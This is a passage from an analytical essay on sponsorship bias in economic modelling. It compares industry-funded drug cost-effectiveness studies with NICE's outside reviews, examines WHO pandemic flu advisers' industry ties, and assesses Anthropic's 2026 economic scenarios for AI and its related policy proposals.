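| Continues in full for eight years | 1.0 | £18,000 |

The trial result and the price are the same in every row. If the benefit continues, the treatment is plainly good value. If it fades, the figure falls inside NICE's range and the committee must use its judgement, and if it stops, the treatment costs far too much. For the figure to fall below £25,000, the full benefit would have to last just over seven years, about five years longer than anyone has observed.

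Real models can be just as sensitive. Proudfoot, Gautam and colleagues (2022), in *Model parameters influencing the cost-effectiveness of sacubitril/valsartan in heart failure*, reviewed 44 models of a heart drug. In one, the cost per QALY rises from $47,053 to $120,623, past the common American threshold of $50,000, if the benefit lasts only as long as the trial. They also cite an analysis of implanted defibrillators in which the cost was $44,900 if patients kept their survival advantage and $91,500 if it gradually disappeared.

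The review, whose authors include staff of the heart drug's maker, Novartis, reports that the drug was cost-effective in 37 of the 41 models for patients treated outside hospital. But 21 of the 41 were national adaptations of one base model, so the models provide far fewer than 41 separate checks. The models in which the drug was poor value generally covered fewer years. The review recommends that future models cover patients' whole lives, which is sensible for a chronic disease but also makes the drug look like better value.

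Technical advisers to NICE recommend modelling all three possibilities in the table, according to *Flexible Survival Extrapolation with Blended Hazards*. Canada's drug agency recommends the same and considers a fading benefit generally the most plausible. Neither agency prescribes a method for calculating how fast the benefit fades, so the modeller still has a good deal of freedom.

### Measuring sponsorship bias

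Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, used a Tufts University registry of cost-effectiveness analyses from medical journals. They began with 10,002 analyses and dropped 1,810 that gave too little information about the result. Of the remaining 8,192, published between 1976 and 2021, makers of drugs, medical devices or biotechnology products had paid for all or part of 2,437, or 29.7 per cent. For each analysis, Xie and Zhou took the first cost per QALY in the registry, usually the main estimate, and checked whether it fell below each of three common thresholds.

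| Threshold per QALY | Adjusted odds ratio for a result below it, sponsored against unsponsored | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2.06 | 1.82 to 2.33 |
| $100,000 | 2.95 | 2.52 to 3.44 |
| $150,000 | 3.34 | 2.80 to 3.99 |

Odds are the share of analyses with a given result divided by the share without it. Among sponsored analyses, 78.1 per cent had results below $50,000, or odds of about 3.6 to 1. Among the others, 65.4 per cent did, or 1.9 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives a raw odds ratio of 1.9, which statistical adjustment raises to 2.06. Comparing the percentages directly, sponsored analyses were only about a fifth more likely to have results below $50,000, not twice as likely.

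The odds ratio grows with the threshold because sponsored analyses seldom reached unfavourable results for the product. Only 7.3 per cent of them put the cost above $150,000 or found the treatment both worse and more expensive than the alternative, compared with 19.2 per cent of unsponsored analyses.

The adjustment matters because almost three-quarters of sponsored analyses concerned drugs, compared with just over a third of the others. Xie and Zhou therefore used regression to compare analyses that were alike in disease, region, period of publication, type of treatment, time horizon, whose costs were counted, quality score, and whether they used a model or data from a single trial.

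They also estimated that, among the 5,877 analyses in which the new treatment worked better but cost more, the cost per QALY was 33 per cent lower in sponsored analyses (confidence interval 26 to 40 per cent). If an unsponsored analysis reported $60,000, a comparable sponsored one would on average report about $40,000. Removing extreme values changed the difference to 32 per cent, and counting every result from each analysis changed it to 36 per cent. With every result included, the odds ratios fell to between 1.96 and 2.36, still well above 1.

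Earlier researchers had found the same pattern in smaller samples. *Industry sponsored bias in cost effectiveness analyses* (John-Baptiste and Bell, 2010) describes a comparison of drug studies from 2004 to 2009 in which about 95 per cent of 138 sponsored analyses favoured the drug, compared with half of the unsponsored ones. More recently, *Scoping Review of Published Oncology Meta-analyses in High-Impact Oncology Journals* found that pooled analyses of cancer trials were also more likely to favour a treatment when industry had sponsored the work or paid its authors. This result is related to Xie and Zhou's but does not replicate it, because it concerns a different kind of study.

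### Innocent explanations

A company can choose which products to analyse. It sees its trial results early and has little reason to pay for a model of a product that will obviously fail, whereas an academic may study a treatment because its value is in doubt. A company can also set its price with the payer's threshold in mind. Either practice would lower the cost per QALY in sponsored work, even if nobody slanted a model. The adjustments would not remove this effect, because two drugs for the same cancer can differ greatly in merit and price.

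Unpublished work also complicates the comparison. About 70 per cent of published results were below $50,000 and only about 20 per cent were above $100,000, which suggests that many unfavourable analyses never appear. Xie and Zhou think that the shortage of unfavourable results has become more severe among sponsored studies and that the true bias could be larger than they measured. That inference is debatable, because if companies mainly withhold unfavourable results, the published gap would exaggerate how far they slant the analyses they do release.

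Xie and Zhou also could not check the comparator, the existing treatment each analysis used to judge the new one. A drug can look good when compared with a weak or outdated treatment. Careless work is a poor explanation for the favourable results, though, because a larger share of sponsored analyses than of others scored above 5 on the registry's seven-point quality scale. A study can follow the reporting rules closely and still use favourable assumptions.

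One result points toward slanted assumptions. Xie and Zhou found a clear gap among analyses built on models, where modellers choose inputs from many sources and project them years ahead, but no significant difference among analyses built on patient data from a single trial. If companies merely picked better products, a gap should appear in both groups. But there may have been too few trial-based analyses to reveal a real difference, since models made up about 90 per cent of both the sponsored and the unsponsored analyses, according to *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*, a critical commentary on the study.

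Comparing two estimates of the same drug's cost-effectiveness, made for the same decision, avoids most of these problems. England has produced such pairs since 1999.

### England's outside review

When NICE began, it commissioned university groups to produce their own cost-effectiveness estimates alongside the manufacturer's. Miners, Garau and Fidan (2005), in *Comparing estimates of cost effectiveness*, reviewed the first 62 appraisals and were able to compare the two sets of estimates in 27. Using one pair of estimates from each, they found that the manufacturer's cost per QALY was lower in 21, the same in two and higher in four. The company's choice of a promising product cannot explain that result, because both estimates were for the same product.

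NICE added a faster procedure in 2006, and *NICE and Fair?* describes how it moved work from academics to industry. The manufacturer now supplies the main model, and an academic group commissioned by NICE examines it in detail. *Inside the ‘Black Box’ of Pharmaceuticalisation* criticises the change because academics who once had time for an independent analysis were left only to review manufacturers' data. A reviewer who starts from the manufacturer's model may correct its numbers and still accept its basic design.

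The group nevertheless receives the working model, including parts the company keeps confidential. As *Trastuzumab Deruxtecan for Treating HER2-Positive Unresectable or Metastatic Breast Cancer* explains in its account of one appraisal, the reviewers check the evidence against NICE's rules, ask whether the company has interpreted it properly and look for evidence it left out. They then change the assumptions they doubt and run the model again. A reviewer of AI scenarios would need similar access to do the same. A NICE committee weighs both the company's version and the reviewers' version. Unless it approves the medicine outright, it publishes a draft decision, and the company can respond with new analysis or a lower price before the decision is final.

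*The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses* (Carroll et al., 2017) examined 100 appraisals completed between September 2009 and September 2014. In 93 of them the reviewers had produced new estimates, typically seven per appraisal and in one case 29. They corrected unmistakable errors in 35 per cent of their reports and departures from NICE's rules or good practice in 18 per cent. In 89 per cent they tested matters of judgement, where the company's assumption was reasonable but so was another.

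The judgements tend to change the result more than the mistakes do. For the cancer drug pemetrexed, the company estimated a cost of £33,732 per QALY. Correcting an arithmetic error raised that by £85, while all the reviewers' changes together raised it to £47,239. An audit that looked only for errors would therefore have barely changed the company's estimate.

At least one of the reviewers' analyses clearly influenced the committee in 72 per cent of the draft decisions that Carroll and colleagues could assess and 47 per cent of the final ones. The share fell partly because companies replied to the draft with new analyses. The researchers had an interest of their own, as their teams at Sheffield and York had carried out nearly a third of the reviews, so they arranged for neither team to extract data from its own reports.

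### How far the estimates move

Studies of cancer drugs show the size of the change most clearly. Ball, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Appraisals by Health Technology Assessment Agencies of Economic Evaluations*, examined British, Canadian and Australian appraisals of 36 uses of cancer drugs. Re-analysis raised the average cost per QALY from $66,000 to $113,000 in the NICE appraisals and from $110,000 to $201,000 in the Canadian ones. Agencies had blacked out some of the figures, so the averages do not cover every drug.

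Drug companies and independent reviewers disagree mostly about how much patients will benefit. *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* (Saluja, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) examined 73 Canadian reviews in which an independent panel gave a low and a high estimate. The companies' estimates averaged $134,241 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), while the panels' low and high estimates averaged $166,382 and $365,018. The two sides broadly agreed on costs, but the companies expected patients to benefit more. They most often disagreed about how many years the model should cover. The panels objected to the company's choice in 50 reviews and shortened the period in 49, sometimes because the model had patients with advanced cancers surviving for 30 or 40 years. At a threshold of $100,000 per QALY, 25 of the 73 treatments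 were cost-effective by the companies' estimates, 16 by the panels' low estimates and four by their high estimates.

These comparisons show that companies and reviewers disagree in a consistent direction, but they don't show who is right. Supran and colleagues could score Exxon's projections against decades of temperature records, whereas none of these studies compares either side's forecast with how long patients lived. Saluja and colleagues think the panels were unlikely to be biased, because each had different academics with no ties to the manufacturer or the payer. Still, a reviewer's job is to find weaknesses, and a company that expects reviewers to raise its figure has a reason to submit a low one.

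The reviewers' number isn't necessarily right, as the case of the blood-thinning drug rivaroxaban shows. Its maker estimated that it cost £18,883 per QALY gained compared with warfarin, the older treatment. The reviewers ran 21 analyses that gave figures as high as £62,568, which the committee at first accepted as possible. After further work, the committee settled on a range of £2,870 to £29,500 and judged the drug an acceptable use of the health service's money.

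Companies say the process has become too cautious. *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025), published by the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, collects their reports on completed appraisals. In 46 of the 78 appraisals where the deciding figure was clear, it was closer to the reviewers' estimate than to the company's. The proportion rose from 55 per cent in 2023–24 to 70 per cent in 2024–25. In seven of 35 appraisals, companies complained that the committee had counted uncertainty twice, by adopting cautious assumptions and then applying a strict threshold. The trade body is an interested party and its sample covers about half of the appraisals, but its figures confirm that the outside reviews influence decisions.

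A higher estimate rarely keeps a drug off the market. Ball and colleagues found that NICE recommended 94 per cent of the cancer treatments in their sample even though re-analysis had nearly doubled the cost per QALY. Discounts partly explain this. In 23 of the appraisals that Carroll and colleagues studied, companies offered a discount after the draft decision, and the recommendation improved in 15 of those. The outside review gives the health service a reason to ask for a lower price. Countries that cannot afford their own reviews have to rely on published analyses and, as Xie and Zhou point out, may pay more as a result.

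### Advisers with industry ties and the plans for pandemic flu

Pandemic planners had no comparable review. In 1999 the World Health Organization (WHO) published its first plan for an influenza pandemic, warning that if a virus like that of 1918 returned, "unparalleled tolls of illness and death would be expected". Governments used this threat scenario and its successors to decide what to buy.

In *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”*, an investigation for the BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Cohen and Carter (2010) traced who had helped write the pandemic plans. WHO had prepared the 1999 plan with the European Scientific Working Group on Influenza. Roche and other makers of flu drugs provided all of the group's funding, which the plan did not mention. Two of the plan's six named authors had taken part in Roche's promotional work or events the year before.

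Two new antivirals reached the market that year, Roche's oseltamivir (Tamiflu) and GlaxoSmithKline's zanamivir (Relenza). Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted 13 to 4 against approving zanamivir, because it seemed to give no added benefit to patients already taking medicines such as paracetamol. The agency's managers approved it anyway. Michael Elashoff, the statistician who had reviewed the data, recalled that the managers wanted "something on the market in case of a pandemic". If he is right, the pandemic scenario had already lowered the standard of evidence for the drugs that planners would later recommend.

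WHO's 2004 guidance told countries considering antivirals that they "will need to stockpile in advance". Fred Hayden wrote the section on these drugs while Roche was paying him for lectures and consultancy. He was also a main author of a Roche-sponsored study that reported that oseltamivir cut hospital admissions by 60 per cent. Arnold Monto and Karl Nicholson, who wrote two other sections, had received money from both of the drugs' manufacturers. All three had disclosed such ties in journals or said that WHO required declarations, but WHO did not disclose the ties alongside the guidance and refused to release the declaration forms when the BMJ asked for them.

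Many countries followed the advice. Britain held 33.5 million doses of antivirals when swine flu, a new H1N1 virus, appeared in April 2009, and within days ministers decided to raise the stock to 50 million. WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June. It estimated that two billion people were likely to catch the virus and, according to the risk researcher Gerd Gigerenzer, kept that estimate even after the southern hemisphere's winter had produced far fewer cases. The pandemic was less severe than earlier ones.

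*Academics and competing interests in H1N1 influenza media reporting* (Mandeville, O'Neill and colleagues, 2013) reports that Britain spent an estimated £1 billion on drugs and vaccines for the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. The United States ordered vaccine ingredients worth $932 million on a single day in May. *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, a BMJ editorial, cites a JP Morgan estimate that companies made $7 billion to $10 billion from vaccines alone. A year after the pandemic was declared, billions of dollars' worth of antivirals lay unused in warehouses.

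### What the critics got wrong

Cohen and Carter also suggested that drug companies might have had supporters on the secret committee that advised WHO to declare a pandemic, because the declaration activated vaccine contracts. Butler, in *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*, showed that Britain, France, Canada and other countries had placed large orders weeks before the declaration. "You are absolutely right," Cohen and Carter replied. But Mandeville and colleagues record that Britain decided in May to buy vaccine for 45 per cent of its people, then signed contracts on 26 June, after the declaration, for enough to give everyone two doses. Nobody showed that a paid adviser caused that increase.

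Critics were also suspicious because, in the spring of 2009, WHO had dropped a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from its description of a pandemic. WHO replied that it had settled the revision in February, before the virus appeared. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist, told Butler that the 2004 guidance had drawn on a panel of 22 people and that it was naive to think three of them had controlled it. Mara (2010) reports in *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* that Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, denied that commercial interests had entered her decisions "for one second".

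The pandemic's mildness is weak evidence that the planners were wrong. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, argued that health agencies ought to prepare for a severe pandemic, and buying fire insurance isn't a mistake just because the house didn't burn down. Whether antivirals would have worked in a severe pandemic is a separate question, and the manufacturers held the evidence needed to answer it.

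Mandeville and colleagues found a link between academics' industry ties and their warnings about risk. They read 425 British newspaper articles from April to July 2009 and searched for the industry ties of the 61 academics quoted. Where an article also gave an official view of the risk, they compared the academic's assessment with it. Academics with ties made 35 of the 44 assessments that were gloomier than the official one, but only 10 of the other 30. After allowing for people who were quoted several times, the odds of a gloomier assessment were 5.8 times as high for academics with ties as for those without. Only three articles mentioned a possible conflict of interest.

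As with the cost-effectiveness models, selection may explain part of this. A scientist who has long believed that flu is dangerous is more likely to work on flu drugs, and companies are more likely to hire that scientist. Nicholson argued that companies and the people who work with them have some of the most relevant knowledge, so WHO would be less well informed without them. Barbara Mintzes, a pharmacology researcher, proposed consulting such experts but keeping them off the committees that make the decisions.

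Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired the committee that reviewed WHO's response. He told the BMJ that for experts whose judgement influences policy, "revealing is not enough". His committee also had a problem with independence, because 13 of its 29 members came from the same roster as the emergency committee. The committee reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of misconduct, but it criticised WHO for failing to disclose its advisers' interests promptly.

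The dispute over the drugs took longer to settle. In 2009 reviewers from the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses medical evidence, could not verify the claim that oseltamivir cut hospital admissions by 60 per cent, because they lacked the full trial data. Pekka Kurki, who had helped assess the drug for the European regulator in 2002, said his team had also found its effects "clear but not very impressive", with no demonstrated effect on serious complications. Flu was mild during the trials, which made such complications hard to study. Once the manufacturers had released their trial reports, Cochrane published a fuller review in 2014, ten years after WHO advised stockpiling. The reviewers concluded that oseltamivir shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

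## Anthropic's scenarios for the US economy in 2030

AI developers have begun to publish economic models. In September 2026, Anthropic released three scenarios for the American economy in 2030, with a website where anyone can change the assumptions. No agency checks an AI company's model before policymakers rely on it, as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does for drug companies' models before England's health service relies on them. But Anthropic's economists published their equations and inputs, so readers can redo the calculations.

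*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents modest, substantial and extreme scenarios without assigning probabilities to them. Its five authors include Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, and Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist who advised the company before joining it. They write that the views are their own and not necessarily Anthropic's, and that they used Claude, the company's AI model, as a research and writing assistant.

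### From tasks to GDP

The model treats each job as a bundle of tasks. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's public website, uses a nurse as its example. AI can't bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions, which economists call augmentation. It may also record vital signs without the nurse, which is automation, and it may create new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients.

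Users of the website set five inputs: how much work AI can do, how widely people use it for that work, how much more productive it makes them, how much of the work it does alone, and how easily displaced workers find jobs in other occupations. The three scenarios also differ in how many new tasks appear and how quickly growing occupations advertise jobs.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
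|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| AI's resulting share of all work | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that is automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The economists estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 per cent of tasks and people used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 per cent of all work. That share would have to grow about 21-fold in three and a half years to reach the extreme scenario, and about threefold to reach the modest one.

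A simple formula gives the approximate gain in productivity:

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × share of tasks affected × share of use × gain per task

The 0.6 is labour's share of national income. The gain per task is a logarithm, so the 0.45 in the substantial scenario is equivalent to a gain of 57 per cent. That scenario gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 per cent. GDP rises by 8.3 per cent, which is more than this, because automated work needs equipment and the capital stock grows by 14 per cent.

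Automation also changes who receives income. When a machine takes over a task, the whole wage bill for that task goes to the machine's owner, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. New tasks return some of the money to workers.

The model has two groups of workers. Managers, professionals, and sales and office staff hold 62 per cent of jobs, and AI affects only their work. Those who lose their jobs must mostly look for work in the other group, which includes electricians and care assistants. In past US data, 19 per cent of job-finders from the first group moved to the second and 11 per cent moved the other way. These shares correspond to odds of 0.23 and 0.12, and the square root of their product is 0.17, so someone searching outside their own group counts as 0.17 of an ordinary job-seeker. Korinek and colleagues lower this figure to 0.08 in the substantial scenario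 and 0.04 in the extreme one, because many people would be competing for jobs that employers had not yet created.

The economists also assume that pay adjusts slowly, with knowledge workers' wages taking a year to close half the gap to the level at which everyone would have work. They acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a figure for this speed. In the extreme scenario, the choice largely determines whether workers are hurt through lower pay or unemployment. If wages adjusted at once, knowledge workers' pay would end up 42 per cent below its path without AI, but only 2.6 per cent of them would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, their pay would hold up but 24 per cent would be unemployed.

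### Who receives the gain

The first eight rows of this table come from the economists' results. The last two are GDP multiplied by the shares going to labour and capital.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
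| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Knowledge workers' wages, against no AI | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages, against no AI | | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| GDP, trillions of 2025 dollars | 33.6 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| Labour income, trillions | 20.1 | 20.3 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Capital income, trillions | 13.4 | 13.8 | 15.9 | 24.3 |

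Workers as a group receive about $20 trillion in every scenario. Nearly four-fifths of the gain goes to capital in the modest scenario, about nine-tenths in the substantial one and practically all of it in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues state the extreme result explicitly in their paper. The website says that total labour income "is barely changed", so readers have to infer that practically all the gain goes to capital.

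In the extreme scenario, workers' total pay stays roughly steady, but knowledge workers lose 31 per cent of their combined pay, or about $3.9 trillion a year, and other workers gain nearly as much. The economists calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore the knowledge workers' income.

AI developers are among the owners of capital, but the model has only one kind of capital, so it can't separate their gains from those of a landlord or a pension fund. At the model's depreciation rate of 5 per cent, replacing worn-out equipment would take about $3 trillion of the extra $11 trillion in capital income. Owners' income after depreciation would still roughly double, from about $8 trillion to $15 trillion.

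Whether total labour income stays flat depends heavily on how fast the country can add capital. In the main results, the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in its rental rate. If it grew by only 1 per cent, labour income in the extreme scenario would be about 17 per cent lower than without AI, and if capital were unlimited at an unchanged return, labour income would be about 17 per cent higher. The economists report the GDP and labour shares behind these figures, and say they neither measured how strongly capital responds to its rental rate nor varied that response between scenarios.

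The economists admit that their figure for new capital is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They defend it by arguing that investors around the world finance computing equipment, and that companies can build it in a year or two. Capital in the model is worth about three and a half times GDP, so the 56 per cent increase in the extreme scenario comes to about $66 trillion, nearly two years of American output. The economists did not model the saving that would pay for it. If less capital were available, growth would be slower and workers would do worse.

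### Whether the results serve Anthropic

Anthropic published a scenario in which nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed, which a company that only wanted to reassure people would hardly do. The finding that the whole gain goes to capital also gives legislators a reason to tax capital, which would cost Anthropic's owners money. Anthropic's earlier analysis of conversations with Claude estimated the gain per task at 1.6 in logarithms, which means that people work about five times as fast. Korinek and colleagues instead started from a much less flattering 0.30 to 0.45, citing field trials and evidence from leading firms.

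A company writing for investors would have had little reason to include the modest scenario, in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth, or to say that none of the three scenarios can be ruled out. Investors could still read the same results as good news, since capital owners' income roughly doubles in the extreme scenario.

The choice of scenarios is a better test for bias than guesses about motive. Korinek and colleagues vary how fast AI advances and spreads, and how much disruption a given amount of AI causes. Either could be high while the other is low, but both rise together across their three scenarios, so readers see mass unemployment only alongside growth of 15 per cent a year.

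A footnote in the paper describes another scenario, in which AI's abilities, use and productivity gains follow the substantial scenario, but automation and the difficulty of changing jobs follow the extreme one. No new tasks appear, and capital expands slowly. GDP rises by 7.2 per cent, and total labour income falls by about $1.4 trillion. Compensating knowledge workers for their losses would take 84 per cent of the GDP gain, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario.

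This combination would be the hardest for a government to handle, since it brings heavy losses without a boom to pay for them. The case for restricting automation is also strongest here. Anthropic writes on the website that in the worst scenarios for knowledge workers "society is far wealthier", so the challenge is to share the gains. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, similarly told NPR that such growth would give policymakers options "unimaginable today" and that they "should get ready to spend" (Michigan Public, *A new Anthropic model*). A finance ministry that planned around the three named scenarios could easily agree with him, and would be poorly prepared for the one in the footnote.

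### What the model leaves out

The economists list many omissions. They say that weak demand would amplify job losses and that their estimates of AI's effect on innovation are probably too low. The other directions in this table are inferences from how the model works.

| Omission | Likely effect on output | Likely effect on workers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy responses | Lower if governments restrict AI, higher if they speed up building or retraining | Better with transfers or retraining |
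| Business cycles | Lower in a recession, higher in a boom | Worse in a recession, better in a boom |
| Lower spending by people who lose their jobs | Lower | Worse |
| Financial crash | Lower | Worse |
| Spending on data centres | Higher while building lasts | Better for construction trades |
| Catastrophes | Much lower | Much worse |
| Capable robots | Higher | Worse for manual workers |
| AI research that speeds up AI | Higher | Probably worse for knowledge workers |

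Robots may matter most for the distribution of income. In the extreme scenario, electricians, builders and other workers outside the affected group earn a third more, and total labour income holds steady only because of their gains. If robots could do those jobs, the wage gains would shrink and displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into. Korinek and colleagues give the lack of robots as their main reason for stopping at 2030.

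Anthropic says on the website that the extreme scenario would likely require recursive self-improvement, but the model has no loop in which better AI produces still better AI. The authors instead include the benefits of self-improvement in the assumed gain per task. The model's separate research channel raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030, so the explosive growth comes from the inputs they chose.

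The scenarios are also less useful for planning because they leave out policy. McCrory, quoted in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, said that "we have agency over which future is likely to materialize". A user can approximate a slower roll-out by lowering the adoption figure, but can't adjust taxes on AI or benefits for the unemployed because the model doesn't include them.

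Several of the missing forces would make AI look more dangerous or less profitable, so leaving them out suits a developer. But the economists state these omissions plainly, and standard growth models leave out most of the same forces. Gizmodo called the outcomes missing from the chart "probably as noteworthy" as those on it. *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) mainly criticizes the model for calculating what the economy can produce without accounting for whether anyone can afford to buy it.

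### The economists who reviewed it

Anthropic thanks 18 outside economists for detailed comments on a draft. They include Daron Acemoglu, who has long doubted that AI will bring large gains, and Ben Moll, who studies inequality and growth. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

The reviewers' comments changed the part of the model that matters most to Anthropic. Several pointed out that AI may raise the return on capital, giving capital's owners more of the gain, and the authors added this effect. With the return held fixed, labour income in the extreme scenario would have been about 17 per cent higher than without AI, instead of flat. Reviewers also prompted the authors to let wages diverge between the two groups of workers. As with the drug models that NICE's reviewers re-ran, outside criticism made the result less favourable to the sponsor's product.

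Other objections remain open. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. More than one thought the authors might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress. Reviewers also noted that the model doesn't follow individual workers, so it gives only a rough estimate of the costs of losing a job. Anthropic reports these criticisms in its own summary without saying who made which, so readers can't tell whether Acemoglu or Moll accepts the final version.

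Moll has since publicly dismissed predictions of double-digit growth within the next decade, in an essay with fellow economist Alex Imas that Nolan reports on. Moll argues that such growth would require five things to all go right: automation spreads far faster than it ever has, people keep buying whatever AI makes cheap, demand absorbs all the new output, no major AI-related cyber incident occurs, and AI starts improving itself. He suspects that people in the AI industry extrapolate from their own sector to the whole economy, as he says industry insiders did in Germany's gas crisis of 2022.

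Korinek and colleagues place the modest scenario slightly above Acemoglu's estimate and close to those of OECD economists. The substantial scenario resembles forecasts that banks and consultancies published in 2023, including one that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The extreme scenario lies well beyond these and matches work on human-level AI, some of it by Korinek himself. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on AI economics, describes an AI Futures Project scenario with even higher growth. In that scenario, from an independent forecasting group, the economy grows by 50 per cent in 2032 even though the United States and China have agreed to slow AI down.

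### What the public expects

The authors also commissioned a survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Respondents estimated when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and answered questions about the other four inputs. With these answers, the model produced a median GDP gain of 8.6 per cent and unemployment of 4.6 per cent, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. On its website, Anthropic rounds these to 10 per cent and around 5 per cent.

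This makes the middle scenario look like a public consensus, but nobody in the survey forecast GDP or unemployment. The medians come from the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. For every input the survey did not cover, the authors used the value from the substantial scenario.

The estimate also depends on which eight tasks the survey listed. For those tasks, the median knowledge worker's answers imply that AI will be able to do 71 per cent of knowledge work by 2030. Asked about their own working hours, respondents gave a median answer of 27 per cent. At that lower figure, AI would be able to do about 17 per cent of the economy's tasks, less than even the modest scenario's 20 per cent. Korinek and colleagues report the discrepancy in an appendix and say it is common in surveys about new technology. Opinions also varied widely, and about 30 per cent of respondents expected AI to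 save no time even on tasks that suit it.

### The policy proposals

Anthropic says the model will inform its policy proposals, but it began making proposals before it published the model. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) sorted nine policy ideas, mostly from outside economists and think tanks, by how severe the disruption might be. In June, three months before the model appeared, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for the US government with three tiers, each tied mainly to the unemployment rate.

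| Tier | Unemployment | Main proposals | September scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, training grants | Modest (3.9%), substantial (4.6%) |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, rules to manage the pace of displacement | Extreme (11.9%) |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; possible taxes on capital, consumption or AI use | Extreme, by some measures |

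The framework does not define a historical peak. Korinek and colleagues compare the extreme scenario with the worst annual unemployment rate after the 2008 financial crisis, which was slightly below 10 per cent, and by that measure the scenario reaches the top tier. But the monthly rate came close to 15 per cent in April 2020, and unemployment reached about 25 per cent in the Depression. By either measure, Anthropic's most extreme published scenario falls short of the level at which the company would consider new taxes on AI.

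Unemployment is also a poor guide to how the split of income between labour and capital changes. In the substantial scenario, it stays below 5 per cent while capital takes about nine-tenths of the gain. Labour's share of income falls by four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as in the four decades after 1980. Anthropic does tell governments to watch wages and labour's share as well, and its first tier would give people investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies. Those accounts would spread some of the gain but also give voters a stake in the industry's success.

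Windfall Trust also criticises the trigger because the unemployment rate excludes people who give up looking for work or never find a first job, so it responds late and understates the harm. Windfall Trust suggests tracking hiring and labour force participation instead. The newsletter also questions whether the framework is a "credible commitment or cheap talk", since Anthropic had not promised the public any of its own shares. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduced the framework, does commit $350 million, with $200 million for policy research and $150 million for a fellowship programme.

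The 2025 list placed taxes on computing power or AI output among ideas for moderate disruption. The 2026 framework moved levies on AI use to the highest tier, as something the company is "not yet ready to advocate", which favours Anthropic. The list also recommended faster permits for data centres and power lines in nearly all circumstances. The framework leaves that request out, which goes against Anthropic's interest. The list did not claim to state Anthropic's own positions, so the comparison is better evidence of a change in what the company published than of a change in its views.

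Anthropic concedes more in the second tier. If unemployment reached about 10 per cent, it would support regulations and incentives to manage how fast firms displace workers. It insists that the rules apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. That condition protects Anthropic from its competitors, but the reason for it is also a sound argument for regulation over voluntary restraint.

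### Amodei's job-loss forecasts

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given the probabilities and dates that his economists avoid. Lichtenberg (2026) traces his statements in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May 2026 he stressed that people whose jobs were mostly automated could become far more productive at the remaining work, and in June he warned that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

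Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range, with unemployment of 11.9 per cent, near the bottom. The company's economists modelled nothing close to 20 per cent. His claim about entry-level jobs can't be compared with the model, which does not distinguish workers by age or experience. Amodei said "could", and his five years run until May 2030, so the forecast has not failed. Still, unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June 2026, just after the earliest date he gave.

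McCrory published his own reading of the evidence in July 2026. He found no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far and no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. He did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment over the following year. He agreed with Amodei that young workers in exposed jobs were most at risk, and noted that hiring of these workers had weakened.

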